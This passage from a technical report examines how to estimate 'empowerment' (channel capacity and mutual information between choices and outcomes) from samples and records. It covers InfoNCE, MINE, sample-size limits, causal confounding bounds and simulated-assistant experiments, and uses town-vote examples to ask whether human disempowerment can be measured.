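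In later, less favourable tests, Zhao and colleagues found that variational estimates approached the true pattern of empowerment in simple systems but not in more complicated ones. They also describe variational methods as often unstable in training and as needing many samples.

The algorithm doesn't require known transition probabilities, but it does require samples from them. Each time the source distribution changes, the agent tries actions in the new proportions and observes the outcomes. Mohamed and Rezende therefore refer to "data obtained by interaction with the environment". Archival data can't supply new outcomes for choices that people rarely or never made.

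When only observational records are available, the source is fixed at the observed distribution of choices. The bound therefore applies to effective empowerment, and only if the recorded association is causal.

Another difficulty is that the entropy of human choices must be estimated from the data, whereas a designer who picks a robot's source knows its entropy. *Learning Channel Capacity with Neural Mutual Information Estimator* (Li, She and colleagues, 2023) lists the need to know this entropy as the limitation of the decoder bound. Suppose a researcher estimates the cautious town's entropy from one set of 200 votes and the decoder's average from another. About one time in eight, the first set will include 14 or more yes votes instead of the expected ten. The estimated entropy is then at least 0.366 bits instead of 0.286, and the error of at least 0.08 bits exceeds the town's effective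 empowerment. Using the same records for both terms cancels some of the error. For choices such as written comments or a year of purchases, counting frequencies won't work, so the researcher needs a second model to estimate the entropy.

### Picking the true outcome from a list

A contrastive estimator avoids the entropy problem by replacing the unknown distribution of choices with one that the researcher controls. The best-known version is InfoNCE, which Aaron van den Oord and colleagues introduced in 2018 as a way to train neural networks on unlabelled data. The researcher takes a recorded choice $a$ and its real outcome, adds $K-1$ outcomes drawn at random from other records, and shuffles the list. A network gives each candidate a positive score $f(a,s'_i)$, and the probability it assigns to candidate $i$ being the real outcome is that candidate's share of the total score. If $s'_1$ stands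 for the real outcome, the estimate is

$$I_{\text{NCE}} = \log_2 K + \mathbb{E}\left[\log_2 \frac{f(a,s'_1)}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} f(a,s'_j)}\right].$$

This is the decoder bound with the position of the real outcome in the list replacing the choice. The entropy of the position is exactly $\log_2 K$ because the researcher shuffled the list. $I_{\text{NCE}}$ is therefore a lower bound on the information the list gives about the position, given the choice.

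We still need to show that the list reveals at most $I(A;S')$. The previous section showed that mutual information is at most the average divergence of the rows from any reference distribution. Here each position has one row, and the reference is a list of $K$ random outcomes. A list containing the real outcome differs from the reference only at that outcome's position, so its divergence is that of $p(s'|a)$ from the overall outcome distribution $p(s')$, whatever that position is. Averaged over the choices, this divergence is $I(A;S')$. *Decomposed Mutual Information Estimation for Contrastive Representation Learning* (2021) also derives InfoNCE from the decoder bound. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) derives it by comparing each conditional distribution with the average over a batch.

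Because a log-probability is never positive, the formula also limits $I_{\text{NCE}}$ to at most $\log_2 K$, however strong the real connection is. This limit is 8 bits for $K=256$. With 80 yearly observations, there are at most 80 distinct records to choose from, so the limit is 6.3 bits.

The estimate falls short even when the true value is below the ceiling. Consider a town that reliably picks one of four plans, each equally often. It has two bits of influence, but a list of four candidates often repeats the plan that was really picked, and no classifier can tell which copy is the real outcome. The best possible InfoNCE estimate is 1.32 bits with four candidates and 1.97 with 64. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, stress that InfoNCE never reaches the true value for any finite $K$. They are right, but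 the limits they give for a true value of two bits, 1.19 and 1.93 bits, are too low, since the estimates for this town can exceed both. When influence is weak, the shortfall soon becomes negligible as candidates are added. For the first town, whose true value is 0.278 bits, the estimate is at most 0.139 bits with two candidates and 0.274 with 64.

InfoNCE learns the scores only up to a factor that can differ between choices, because multiplying every score in a list by the same number leaves the probabilities unchanged. Ryu and colleagues remove this ambiguity with InfoNCE-anchor, which adds lists that contain no real outcome and trains the classifier to recognise these too. The scores then estimate the ratio of $p(s'|a)$ to $p(s')$, and averaging the logarithm of that ratio over real pairs gives an estimate of the mutual information. In their experiments, InfoNCE-anchor had much less bias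 than InfoNCE and kept its low variance. But its estimate is no longer a lower bound on the mutual information, because errors in the ratio can make it too high or too low.

### How much a sample can guarantee

The ceiling of $\log_2 K$ belongs to one estimator, so a better one might seem able to escape it. MINE, the Mutual Information Neural Estimator, has no such ceiling in its formula. It trains a network $T$ to give high values to real pairs and low values to pairs whose outcomes have been shuffled, using a bound due to Monroe Donsker and Srinivasa Varadhan:

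$$I(A;S') \ge \mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[T] - \ln \mathbb{E}_{\text{shuffled}}\left[e^{T}\right].$$

The result is in nats, which use natural logarithms; one nat is about 1.44 bits. The estimate is unreliable when a few extremely rare pairs dominate the average of $e^T$, because a sample will usually not contain them. An event with probability $1/N$ is missing from a sample of $N$ at least a quarter of the time. If $T$ is very large on a missing event, the sample average is far too low and the estimated mutual information far too high.

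McAllester and Stratos (2020), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, prove that this kind of problem affects every method that offers a guarantee. Suppose a rule turns $N$ independent samples into a number that, for every possible distribution, is at most the true mutual information with probability at least 0.99. Then for any distribution and any $N$ of at least 50, that number is at most $2\ln N + 5$ nats with probability at least 0.96. The theorem also corrects the claim, in the paper that introduced MINE, that a moderate number of samples is enough. McAllester and Stratos found an error in the proof of that claim.

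A simpler version of their argument shows where the logarithm comes from. Let $P$ be the distribution of real pairs and $Q$ that of shuffled pairs, so that the mutual information is the divergence of $P$ from $Q$. Suppose the researcher even knows $P$ exactly and has to learn about $Q$ from $N$ samples. Now imagine a slightly different distribution,

$$\tilde Q = \left(1-\tfrac{1}{N}\right)Q + \tfrac{1}{N}P.$$

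$\tilde Q$ gives every pair at least $1/N$ of the probability that $P$ gives it, so the divergence of $P$ from $\tilde Q$ is at most $\ln N$. But at least a quarter of the time, $N$ samples from $\tilde Q$ include none from the $P$ part, and they are then distributed exactly like samples from $Q$. A rule that often returned more than $\ln N$ for $Q$ would therefore often do so for $\tilde Q$, where that value would be too high. A rule that is reliable for every distribution must almost always return less than $\ln N$.

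For a country with 80 yearly observations, $\ln N$ is 4.4 nats, or 6.3 bits, and the general theorem allows at most 13.8 nats, or 19.9 bits. Neither limit matters for a yes-or-no decision, which carries at most one bit. For outcomes that simple, the sampling noise described in the previous section is a much more serious problem than the theorem. The theorem matters when outcomes are described in detail. If the choices are a population's answers to a long survey and the outcome is the full text of the year's legislation, the true figure might be hundreds of bits, but no method could certify more than about 20 without assumptions about the distribution. Doubling the record to 160 years would raise the limit by only two bits. Certifying 100 bits would take about 90 trillion independent observations, and successive years in one country are not independent.

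These limits apply only to lower bounds. Someone worried about disempowerment wants to show that influence has become small, which requires an upper bound. A certified minimum of five bits is compatible with a true value of five or five hundred, so a fall in the minimum does not prove that the true value fell. McAllester and Stratos show that upper bounds on entropy are much easier to estimate, with an error that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$. Since mutual information can't exceed the entropy of the choices, an upper bound on that entropy is also a crude upper bound on effective empowerment, which is 0.286 bits for the cautious town. It does not bound potential empowerment, because the town could vote differently.

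Without the guarantee, estimates can be larger. McAllester and Stratos propose estimating $H(A)$ and $H(A|S')$ separately, each with a predictive model, and subtracting the second from the first. Each model overestimates its entropy, so the difference is neither an upper nor a lower bound. They compared this method with others on pairs of 128-dimensional, normally distributed variables whose mutual information they could calculate. They trained each estimator for 3,000 steps, with a fresh batch of 128 samples at each step, and tuned it to come as close as possible to the known answer. The table gives their results in bits.

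| True value | InfoNCE | MINE | Difference of entropies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 | 6.0 |
| 26.6 | 7.0 | 13.5 | 26.5 |
| 153.3 | 7.0 | 49.9 | 150.3 |

InfoNCE's estimate stopped at $\log_2 128 = 7$ bits, as the theory predicts. The difference-of-entropies estimator did very well, but its models assumed normal distributions, which was correct here. Slightly wrong models did about as well. Each estimator used 384,000 samples in total during training.

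On real text, the difference-of-entropies estimator gave 120 bits for pairs of related news articles and −2.4 bits for shuffled pairs, where the true value is zero. That error is small relative to 120 bits, but it is almost nine times the first town's entire influence over its council.

The other way to avoid the limit is to make assumptions about the distribution. *Learning Efficient Representation for Intrinsic Motivation* (2019) gives the exponential sample requirement as a reason to learn a simplified representation of the agent's world and compute empowerment from that. Zhao and colleagues' linear method also works this way. The limit then no longer applies, but the result depends on whether the simplified form is right, and 80 observations may be too few to check it.

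Newer estimators also rely on structure in the data. *Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) combines a critic network like MINE's with added noise and a rule for stopping training before the estimate diverges. The method can estimate up to about ten bits of mutual information and works with about 10,000 samples of 784-pixel images, but only if a few hidden variables account for the connection. If there are many, it may fail at any realistic sample size. Policies that all move along one left–right scale might meet this condition, but policies on dozens of unrelated issues would not.

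Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, compared classical methods, classifier-based ones such as MINE and InfoNCE, and newer ones that use diffusion models, which also underlie many image generators. Each group beat the others in some settings. The classical methods include nearest-neighbour estimators, which use the distances between similar records. They need no training and little computation, but become unreliable in high dimensions. Diffusion-based estimators have no built-in ceiling at high mutual information, but they need more computation, and Foresti and colleagues still consider it a basic barrier that the number of samples required grows exponentially with the mutual information. For a few dozen yearly records of one or two variables, I expect little benefit from the more computationally demanding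 methods.

### Neural estimates of capacity

Communications engineers have combined these estimators with a search over inputs to compute channel capacity, so the combination could also be used to estimate potential empowerment. One network generates inputs, and another estimates the mutual information between those inputs and the channel's outputs. Training alternates between the two networks, much as in Mohamed and Rezende's method.

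Mirkarimi, Rini and Farsad (2022), in *A Perspective on Neural Capacity Estimation*, tested several estimators in this role, including MINE, SMILE and DINE. SMILE clips the exponential in MINE's formula, which reduces its variance but adds some bias. DINE estimates the directed information that Capdepuy used for agents that react to feedback. The simplest test used a channel that adds normally distributed noise to a number, because there is an exact formula for that channel's capacity. The table gives the average of ten runs, converted to bits.

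| Signal power relative to noise | True capacity | MINE | SMILE | DINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| 100 | 3.33 | 3.32 | 3.06 | 3.19 |
| 10,000 | 6.64 | 6.51 | 6.38 | 5.93 |

MINE was the most reliable of the three overall. Mirkarimi and colleagues left InfoNCE out of the results because its variance was very large once they also optimized the inputs, and it often failed to converge. Another classifier-based method estimated the capacity at 0.26 bits when the true value was about 1.7 bits.

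The starting point of the search also matters, especially when the output is a count. On a channel that outputs the number of detected photons, MINE gave 0.89 bits when the search began from normally distributed inputs and 1.56 bits when it began from a few separate values. An older numerical method put the capacity at 1.37 bits. Social outcomes are often counts, such as the number of bills passed, and a researcher without a known capacity for comparison could not easily tell which starting point to trust.

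Li and colleagues later designed an estimator for the same task that was more accurate and stable than several earlier ones, but its performance also declines when the signal is strong relative to the noise.

All of these methods have to send chosen inputs through the channel. Mirkarimi and colleagues allow a simulated channel instead, including one that a neural network has learned from data. A researcher could in principle train such a simulator on social records. But the method would then search for inputs that produce distinctive outputs in the simulator, and it might find them among choices that people rarely made, where the simulator is least accurate.

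### Latent-predictive empowerment

Levy, Allievi and Konidaris (2024), in *Latent-Predictive Empowerment*, come closer to doing without a transition model. Their method searches for a set of skills, defined as fixed action sequences, that lead to distinguishable end states. To compare thousands of slightly different skill sets, earlier methods of this kind had to carry out many skills from each, which in practice required a simulator.

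Levy and colleagues replace the simulator with a smaller model. It maps an action sequence to a short list of numbers, called a latent state, instead of predicting the whole next observation. A second network, the encoder, maps real end states to the same kind of list. The score of a skill set is

$$\text{score} = I(\text{skill};\,\text{predicted latent state}) - \text{average mismatch},$$

where the mismatch is the divergence between the model's prediction from the actions and the encoder's output for the end state that really followed. The first term rewards skills that use different actions. If two different action sequences end in the same state, the encoder cannot match both predictions, and the mismatch cancels the credit for the apparent variety. Under certain conditions, the highest-scoring skill set also has the most mutual information between skills and real end states.

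In the main five simulated tasks, four of them highly random, the method found skill sets of 6.1 to 12.4 bits. The earlier method, with access to a perfect simulator, found 5.0 to 12.6 bits. In a four-room world with a movable object, where every action also sends the agent to a random room, the new method found 12.4 bits, or about 5,400 distinguishable skills. A version of the earlier method that learned its own simulator found 2.6 bits there.

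The method still requires interaction, even without a simulator. Between updates, the agent carries out its current skills and stores the results, which supply most of the real transitions used in training. An archive of social records resembles this store, except that nobody can add the missing trials. If the model wrongly predicts that an untried action has a distinctive result, the agent can try it and correct the model, whereas a researcher with an archive would keep counting the error as influence. The method also covers mainly short horizons, because a fixed sequence of actions cannot adjust to chance events along the way, which is a serious restriction for policies that take years to have an effect.

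Some of Levy and colleagues' tasks use images of 432 numbers, but the underlying states have only a few dimensions, and the largest task has eight. In October 2026, Ji and colleagues wrote that they knew of no method that maximizes potential empowerment at scale in high-dimensional, continuous settings. The contrastive and variational methods that work at that scale train skills to maximize effective empowerment. Estimating a whole society's potential empowerment over a detailed policy outcome from records alone would therefore be harder than a problem nobody is known to have solved, even for a simulated agent that can try any action.

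## Why correlation between choices and outcomes is not control

The estimators in the previous section use pairs of choices and outcomes. With enough records, they can measure how closely the two are related, but they cannot determine whether the choices caused the outcomes.

### The interventional channel

Potential empowerment is the capacity of the interventional channel, whose rows are $p(s'|do(a))$. To find a row, one takes the equations that describe how each variable arises, replaces the equation for the choice with the value $a$, and leaves the others unchanged. Raginsky (2011), in *Directed Information and Pearl's Causal Calculus*, notes that these distributions form a channel in Shannon's sense, because each value of the choice has its own distribution of outcomes.

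To see how far this channel can be from the recorded frequencies, suppose that party leaders privately toss a fair coin before each ballot and tell their supporters to vote accordingly, and that the voters always obey. The council ignores the vote, but it follows the leaders' coin 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise. In the records, half the votes are yes, and the adoption rate is 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no. The mutual information between vote and outcome is 0.278 bits, the same as for the first town in this report with evenly split votes, and the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm would return the same value as the capacity.

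Now let someone override the ballot and set it to yes. The leaders' coin still comes up no half the time, so

$$p(\text{adopt}|do(\text{yes})) = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.5.$$

Setting the vote to no gives 0.5 as well. The two rows of the interventional channel are identical, so its capacity is zero. More records would only confirm the 0.278 bits. A permutation test would correctly reject chance as an explanation, because the association is real.

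Ay and Polani (2006), in *Information Flows in Causal Networks*, proposed a measure that avoids this error. Their information flow puts the interventional channel into the usual formula for mutual information and keeps the actual frequencies of the choices:

$$I(A \to S') = \sum_a p(a) \sum_{s'} p(s'|do(a)) \log_2 \frac{p(s'|do(a))}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(s'|do(a'))}.$$

In the town that follows its party leaders, the information flow from votes to decisions is zero. When confounders are possible, effective empowerment has to be defined as information flow, and potential empowerment is the maximum of that flow over $p(a)$.

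Applying the formula requires knowledge that records may not contain, however many there are. In an example adapted from Ay and Polani, public opinion and policy each alternate between left and right every year, and are always on opposite sides. In a responsive country, policy copies last year's opinion and opinion copies last year's policy. In an unresponsive country, each reverses its own previous position. The two countries always produce the same records. But if a campaign pushed opinion left in a year when it would have been right, policy would copy it the next year in the responsive country and keep alternating in the unresponsive one. The information flow from opinion to policy, with policy's own past held fixed, is therefore one bit in the responsive country and zero in the unresponsive one.

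### Making an outcome certain and choosing an outcome

Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2023), in *Causal Entropy and Information Gain for Measuring Causal Control*, define a related measure. Causal information gain is the average drop in uncertainty about the outcome when someone sets the choice:

$$I_c = H(S') - \sum_a p'(a)\,H(S'|do(a)),$$

where $p'(a)$ is how often the person intervening sets each value.

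Their example is an ice-cream shop whose daily sales are low, medium or high. Half the days are warm, the shop advertises on a quarter of them, and warmth and advertising each raise sales by one level. More people wear shorts in warm weather, so the number of people in shorts is a good guide to the temperature. The entropy of sales is 1.41 bits.

| | Mutual information with sales (bits) | Causal information gain (bits) |
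|---|---|---|
| People in shorts | 0.56 | 0 |
| Advertising | 0.41 | 0.41 |

Someone who used mutual information to decide how to raise sales would hand out shorts, but this wouldn't work because the 0.56 bits between shorts and sales come entirely from the weather. Only advertising gives the shop any control over sales.

Causal information gain still differs from empowerment. For advertising, it stays at 0.41 bits however often the shop advertises, while information flow rises to the capacity of 0.5 bits if the shop advertises on half its days. This is because causal information gain subtracts from the entropy of sales under the shop's usual habits, while information flow subtracts from the entropy that the interventions produce. If the shop had only one possible action, and that action made sales certain, its causal information gain would be the full 1.41 bits, but its empowerment would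 be zero because it would have nothing to choose between.

Both measures can detect influence that a comparison of averages misses. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *Fundamental Properties of Causal Entropy and Information Gain*, point out that an intervention can make an outcome more certain without changing its average. For example, a council might spend 10 million if the town votes yes, and toss a coin to decide between spending nothing and spending 20 million if it votes no. The vote has no effect on average spending, but anyone who sees the spending can tell how the town voted, so the town has one bit of influence.

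### Control that leaves no correlation

People can also have a great deal of control that does not appear in the records. Suppose a council's draft budget has an even chance of running a deficit each year. A yes vote reverses the draft, turning a deficit into a balanced budget or a balanced budget into a deficit, and a no vote leaves it alone. The voters see the draft first and want a balanced budget, so they vote yes when the draft has a deficit and no when it doesn't. The records therefore show a balanced budget every year, whichever way the vote went.

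Let $U$ be 1 for a draft with a deficit, $A$ be 1 for a yes vote and $Y$ be 1 for a final budget with a deficit. Then $A = U$ and $Y = A \oplus U$, where $\oplus$ means that $Y$ is 1 when exactly one of $A$ and $U$ is 1. The final budget always balances, so its mutual information with the vote is zero. But for any given draft, the vote determines whether the final budget has a deficit, so the town has one bit of potential empowerment every year. A thermostat produces the same pattern when it varies the heating to keep a room at a constant temperature.

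Intervening on the vote does not reveal this control either, if the researcher ignores the draft. Whether the vote is fixed at yes or no, the final budget has a deficit in half of all years, so information flow is zero. Causal information gain is $0 - 1 = -1$ bit, because fixing the vote makes a previously certain budget unpredictable. The 2024 paper by Simoes and colleagues proves that causal information gain can be negative.

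*Quantifying Causal Influences* (Janzing, Balduzzi and colleagues, 2013) uses the same kind of example to argue that information flow misjudges the strength of a single causal link. The information flow from the vote to the budget is zero when the draft is ignored. It is also zero when the draft is held fixed, because the draft determines how these voters vote, and a vote that does not vary carries no information. But the link matters, because without it the budget would no longer always balance.

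Their own measure starts by cutting the link. It feeds the council a random vote, drawn with the town's usual frequencies but without regard to the draft, and compares the results with what really happens:

$$\mathfrak{C}_{A \to Y} = \sum_{a,u,y} p(a,u,y)\log_2\frac{p(y|a,u)}{\sum_{a'} p(a')\,p(y|a',u)}.$$

In the budget example, the numerator is 1 for every outcome that occurs and the denominator is 0.5, so the link strength is one bit. The table compares the measures, in bits, for this town and the town that follows its party leaders.

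| | Votes follow party leaders | Votes correct the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual information in the records | 0.278 | 0 |
| Information flow | 0 | 0 |
| Causal information gain | 0 | −1 |
| Janzing and colleagues' link strength | 0 | 1 |
| Capacity, given the coin or the draft | 0 | 1 |

The objection is serious for effective empowerment, which would be zero for an electorate that corrects every mistake its council makes. It does not affect potential empowerment, because a capacity covers all the ways the town could vote. Janzing and colleagues call mutual information the factual influence and capacity the potential influence. They still prefer to use the actual frequencies, because a capacity can depend on rare choices that sparse data describe badly. Their measure assumes that the researcher knows of every common cause.

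### Adjusting for measured confounders

If the records include the confounder, one can often compute the interventional channel without intervening. With $z$ for the value of the confounder, the adjustment formula is

$$p(s'|do(a)) = \sum_z p(z)\,p(s'|a,z).$$

The recorded frequency $p(s'|a)$ is the same sum with $p(z|a)$ in place of $p(z)$, so it gives extra weight to the circumstances in which people tend to choose $a$. The adjustment removes that extra weight.

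Take a town where half the ballots fall in a boom and half in a slump.

| | Share of yes votes | Adoption rate after a yes | Adoption rate after a no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boom | 80% | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Slump | 20% | 0.3 | 0.1 |

Someone who ignored the economy would find an adoption rate of $0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.3 = 0.78$ after a yes and 0.22 after a no, which gives a channel capacity of 0.240 bits. Weighting booms and slumps equally gives $0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.6$ after a yes and 0.4 after a no, which lowers the capacity to 0.029 bits, so nearly nine tenths of the apparent influence came from the economy.

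People in the town know whether it is in a boom or a slump, so the capacity within each is arguably the better figure. It is 0.047 bits in both, which is higher than the pooled value, as in the first section.

Raginsky gives an exact condition for the adjustment to work. Among the occasions with a given $z$, the recorded outcomes of each choice must have the same distribution they would have if someone set that choice. Measuring all the direct causes of the choice is always enough, so a researcher who knew everything that influences voters would not need to know everything that influences the council. But researchers cannot confirm from the records that a list of causes is complete.

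The condition also applies only to variables that the choice does not affect. If the council hires an architect after a yes vote and then builds the library, the vote may make no difference among years with an architect or among those without one. Adjusting for the architect would then hide the town's influence, even though the vote led the council to hire one.

Adjustment also needs overlap, meaning that every choice must sometimes occur in every circumstance, because the formula uses $p(s'|a,z)$ for each combination. In the budget example, the draft is in the records, but the town never votes no on a deficit or yes on a balanced draft. Half the formula's terms therefore have no data, so the town's one bit of influence cannot be estimated. It could be estimated if the voters voted the wrong way by mistake in 5% of years, for reasons unrelated to anything else. The mutual information between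 votes and budgets would still be exactly zero, but after sorting by draft, a researcher would see a deficit after every mistake and a balanced budget in all other years, and could recover the full bit. With 200 years of records, the estimate would depend on about ten mistakes.

Weighting each record by how unusual its choice was is another way to make the adjustment, and a later section covers it.

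### Bounds when a confounder is unmeasured

Without a measured confounder, the records still limit what the interventional channel can be. Let $e$ be the probability that people make choice $a$. On occasions when they would have chosen $a$ anyway, forcing $a$ changes nothing, so the outcomes follow the recorded distribution $p(s'|a)$. On all other occasions the outcomes would follow some distribution $r(s')$, which nobody has observed because people chose something else. The interventional distribution is therefore a mixture:

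$$p(s'|do(a)) = e\,p(s'|a) + (1-e)\,r(s').$$

Since $r(s')$ cannot be negative, $p(s'|do(a))$ is at least $e\,p(s'|a)$ for every outcome. The ratio of the recorded to the interventional probability is then at most $1/e$, and averaging its logarithm over the recorded outcomes gives

$$D\big(p(s'|a)\,\|\,p(s'|do(a))\big) \le \log_2\frac{1}{e}.$$

*Information-Theoretic Causal Bounds under Unmeasured Confounding* (Jung and Kang, 2026) proves this bound and similar ones for several other measures of divergence. The bound depends only on how common the choice is. The divergence is at most 0.07 bits for a choice that people make 95% of the time, one bit for a choice made half the time, and 4.3 bits for one made 5% of the time, so the bound is loosest for rare choices.

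The cautious town from the first section votes yes 5% of the time, with recorded adoption rates of 0.8 after a yes and 0.2 after a no. If hidden confounders are possible, the mixture formula bounds the adoption rate between 0.19 and 0.24 under $do(\text{no})$, but only between 0.04 and 0.99 under $do(\text{yes})$. The capacity could then be anything from zero to 0.59 bits, almost as wide a range as for the town that never voted yes. That town lacked data on yes votes, whereas the uncertainty here would remain even with unlimited records.

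Balanced votes help only a little. With half the votes yes and the same recorded rates, the adoption rate lies between 0.4 and 0.9 under $do(\text{yes})$ and between 0.1 and 0.6 under $do(\text{no})$. The capacity is highest, at 0.53 bits, when these rates are 0.9 and 0.1, and it is zero when both are 0.5, as in the town that follows its party leaders. The data are even consistent with rates of 0.4 under $do(\text{yes})$ and 0.6 under $do(\text{no})$, which would mean the council tends to defy its voters. Deriving a range like this, instead of a single value, is called partial identification.

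Without further assumptions, recorded choices and outcomes can never rule out zero capacity, because the outcomes might have happened anyway and a hidden cause might have led people to make the matching choices. Such records also cannot prove that influence is very small. For a yes-or-no choice and a yes-or-no outcome, the possible values of the difference between the two interventional adoption rates always form an interval of width one. That interval must reach at least 0.5 in one direction, and two rates that differ by 0.5 have a capacity of at least 0.19 bits. So even if votes and decisions were uncorrelated over a very long record, they would still be compatible with 0.19 bits of influence. Someone trying to detect disempowerment therefore cannot use these worst-case bounds to show that people have influence or that they have lost it.

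For a yes-or-no outcome, the mixture formula gives narrower ranges than the divergence bound derived from it. With balanced votes and a recorded rate of 0.8, a divergence of up to one bit would allow an interventional rate from 0.24 to 0.997, compared with 0.4 to 0.9 from the mixture. Jung and Kang mainly want to bound the averages of outcomes without a maximum, such as spending. But the mixture lets a share $1-e$ of the probability fall anywhere, and that share can move such an average by any amount. Their intervals contained the true effects in simulations, but a finite interval for such an average needs some further restriction on the outcomes.

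### Limiting the complexity of the confounder

Narrowing the range requires an assumption about the confounder. *Approximate Causal Effect Identification under Weak Confounding* (Jiang, Wei and Kocaoglu, 2023) assumes that the confounder is simple, meaning that its entropy $H(Z)$ is at most some number $\theta$, and uses this to restrict the unobserved distribution $r(s')$ in the mixture.

Let $Y_{\text{yes}}$ be the decision that the council would make if someone set the vote to yes. Whether the town really voted yes can be informative about $Y_{\text{yes}}$ only through the confounder, so

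$$I(Y_{\text{yes}};A) \le H(Z) \le \theta.$$

If $\theta$ is small, the council must respond to a forced yes in nearly the same way whether the town would otherwise have voted yes or no. At $\theta = 0$ there is no confounding, so the recorded rates equal the interventional rates.

The table applies this limit to the town with balanced votes and recorded rates of 0.8 and 0.2. The second column expresses each entropy as a confounder consisting of one event, such as a war, that either happens or doesn't. The capacity column combines separate limits for a yes vote and a no vote, so the true ranges could be somewhat narrower.

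| Limit on the confounder's entropy (bits) | Equivalent single event | Adoption rate under do(yes) | Capacity (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.40 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.278 | One ballot in 21 | 0.50 to 0.90 | 0 to 0.53 |
| 0.10 | One in 77 | 0.62 to 0.90 | 0.04 to 0.53 |
| 0.05 | One in 180 | 0.68 to 0.88 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| 0.01 | One in 1,200 | 0.75 to 0.84 | 0.19 to 0.37 |

Limiting the confounder's entropy to less than 0.278 bits establishes that the town has some influence. If choices had no effect, the confounder would have to account for the whole recorded association, and it can't account for more information than its own entropy. A far stricter limit is needed to lower the upper end of the capacity range noticeably, so the assumption is less useful for showing that influence is small.

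Jiang and colleagues also calculate the threshold below which the limit narrows the worst-case range for a given choice. For a yes vote in the balanced town, the threshold is 0.61 bits. A recession that affects one ballot in five has an entropy of 0.72 bits, so knowing that it was the only confounder would not narrow the range. For the cautious town's rare yes votes, the threshold is only 0.21 bits.

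Jiang and colleagues suggest that expert knowledge could justify an entropy limit of 0.1 bits, and add that a confounder with many values may still count as simple if most of those values have similar effects. One of their tests uses census data on income, with age as the hidden confounder. They divided people into those under and over 65, which gave an entropy of 0.12 bits among full-time workers with more schooling. For that group, they calculated that the chance of earning over $50,000 would be between 0.34 and 0.69 if people were made to be in a relationship, and between 0.05 and 0.28 if they were made not to be. Without the entropy limit the two ranges overlap, so the conclusion that the effect is positive depends on the limit.

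But age was in the data, so the researchers could calculate its entropy before treating it as unmeasured. They also had to assume that age differences within each of the two groups hardly matter. For a country's votes and policies, the limit would have to cover all unmeasured common causes combined, including news coverage, lobbying, foreign events and causes that no expert has thought of. A single such cause that splits the ballots evenly already has an entropy of one bit. Adjusting for measured causes first would leave less for the limit to cover, but researchers would still have to justify the limit they chose for the rest. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (Maringgele, 2025) cites Charles Manski's description of this problem as a trade-off between informativeness and credibility. A lottery or an accident that sets the choice avoids the trade-off by removing the confounder,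 and a later section covers such natural experiments.

The calculation is easier to defend in reverse, as the minimum entropy a confounder would need to explain the association without any influence. For the balanced town that minimum is 0.278 bits, which the party leaders' coin easily exceeds. The minimum is higher when choices and outcomes are detailed. If a population's survey answers and its country's laws shared five bits of information, after correction for sampling error, a confounder would need at least five bits of entropy, equivalent to 32 equally likely possibilities. A war or a recession could not have that much on its own, but the party programmes that voters and legislators both read might.

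## Tests on simulated worlds and logged interactions

A simulated world removes much of the doubt about hidden causes because the researcher wrote its rules and can record everything an agent sees before it acts. The researcher can also compare an estimate of empowerment with the value that the rules imply. An estimator that fails under these conditions is unlikely to work on data about votes and laws. Several studies have estimated effective empowerment from trajectories (records of successive states and actions). They mostly report whether the estimates were useful, which is easier to check than whether they were accurate.

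### An assistant trained on estimated empowerment

The method in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* trains an assistant to raise a human's effective empowerment without learning what the human wants. The outcome is the state reached after a random number of steps, with smaller numbers more likely.

Two contrastive classifiers supply the estimate. Each tries to pick the real future state from a list, as in InfoNCE. One sees the current state $s$ and the human's action $a$, and the other sees only the state. (Both also see the assistant's action.) With $f$ for their scores and $g$ for the future state, subtraction gives

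$$f(s,a,g) - f(s,g) = \log\frac{p(g|s,a)}{p(g|s)} + \text{constant}.$$

Averaged over the records, the logarithm on the right is the mutual information between the human's action and the future state. Training cannot determine the constant. This is harmless if the only aim is to train an assistant, because adding 0.3 bits to every estimate does not change which behaviour scores best, but it is a serious problem for measurement. A researcher who refitted the classifiers for each decade might get a different constant each time, so the estimate could fall even if people's influence had not.

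The paper also equates this mutual information with the largest divergence between the outcomes of any one action and the overall mix of outcomes. The two are equal only if the agent's distribution over actions achieves capacity. In the cautious town, the divergence is 1.05 bits for a yes and 0.004 bits for a no. Their average, weighted by how often each vote occurs, is the town's effective empowerment of 0.056 bits. Taking the largest divergence instead would give 1.05 bits, which is more than the 1 bit a yes-or-no decision can carry. The training method uses the average, so the mistake does not affect the experiments.

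In the first experiment, a simulated human walked to a goal on a small grid while an assistant moved obstacles. The researchers compared their assistant with AvE, an earlier method that approximates empowerment from how widely a person's random moves would spread out. With two obstacles, both assistants ended up about equally helpful, though the new one learned more slowly. With more obstacles, up to ten, the new assistant helped much more than AvE, which did worse than an assistant that acted at random.

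The second experiment used Overcooked, a video game in which two cooks share a kitchen. A program trained by imitation took the human's role. The table gives the average reward in three kitchens, including for an assistant that tried to infer the human's goals.

| Kitchen | New method | Goal inference | AvE | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
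| Coordination Ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped Room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

These results are good evidence that the assistant helped, but weak evidence that its estimates were right. The paper presents the grid experiment as a test of whether the method estimates empowerment effectively, but the results show only the rewards that the simulated human earned and don't compare the estimates with the true mutual information. An assistant can help even if its estimates are poor, as long as they tend to be higher when the human has more room to act. No real people took part in either experiment.

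### Checking estimates against counts

Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2026) compared their estimates with separately computed values in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents*. Their method, EELMA, estimates the effective empowerment of AI agents that read and write text. It uses a language model to turn each piece of text into a short list of numbers, then subtracts one contrastive score from another, as the assistant's method does.

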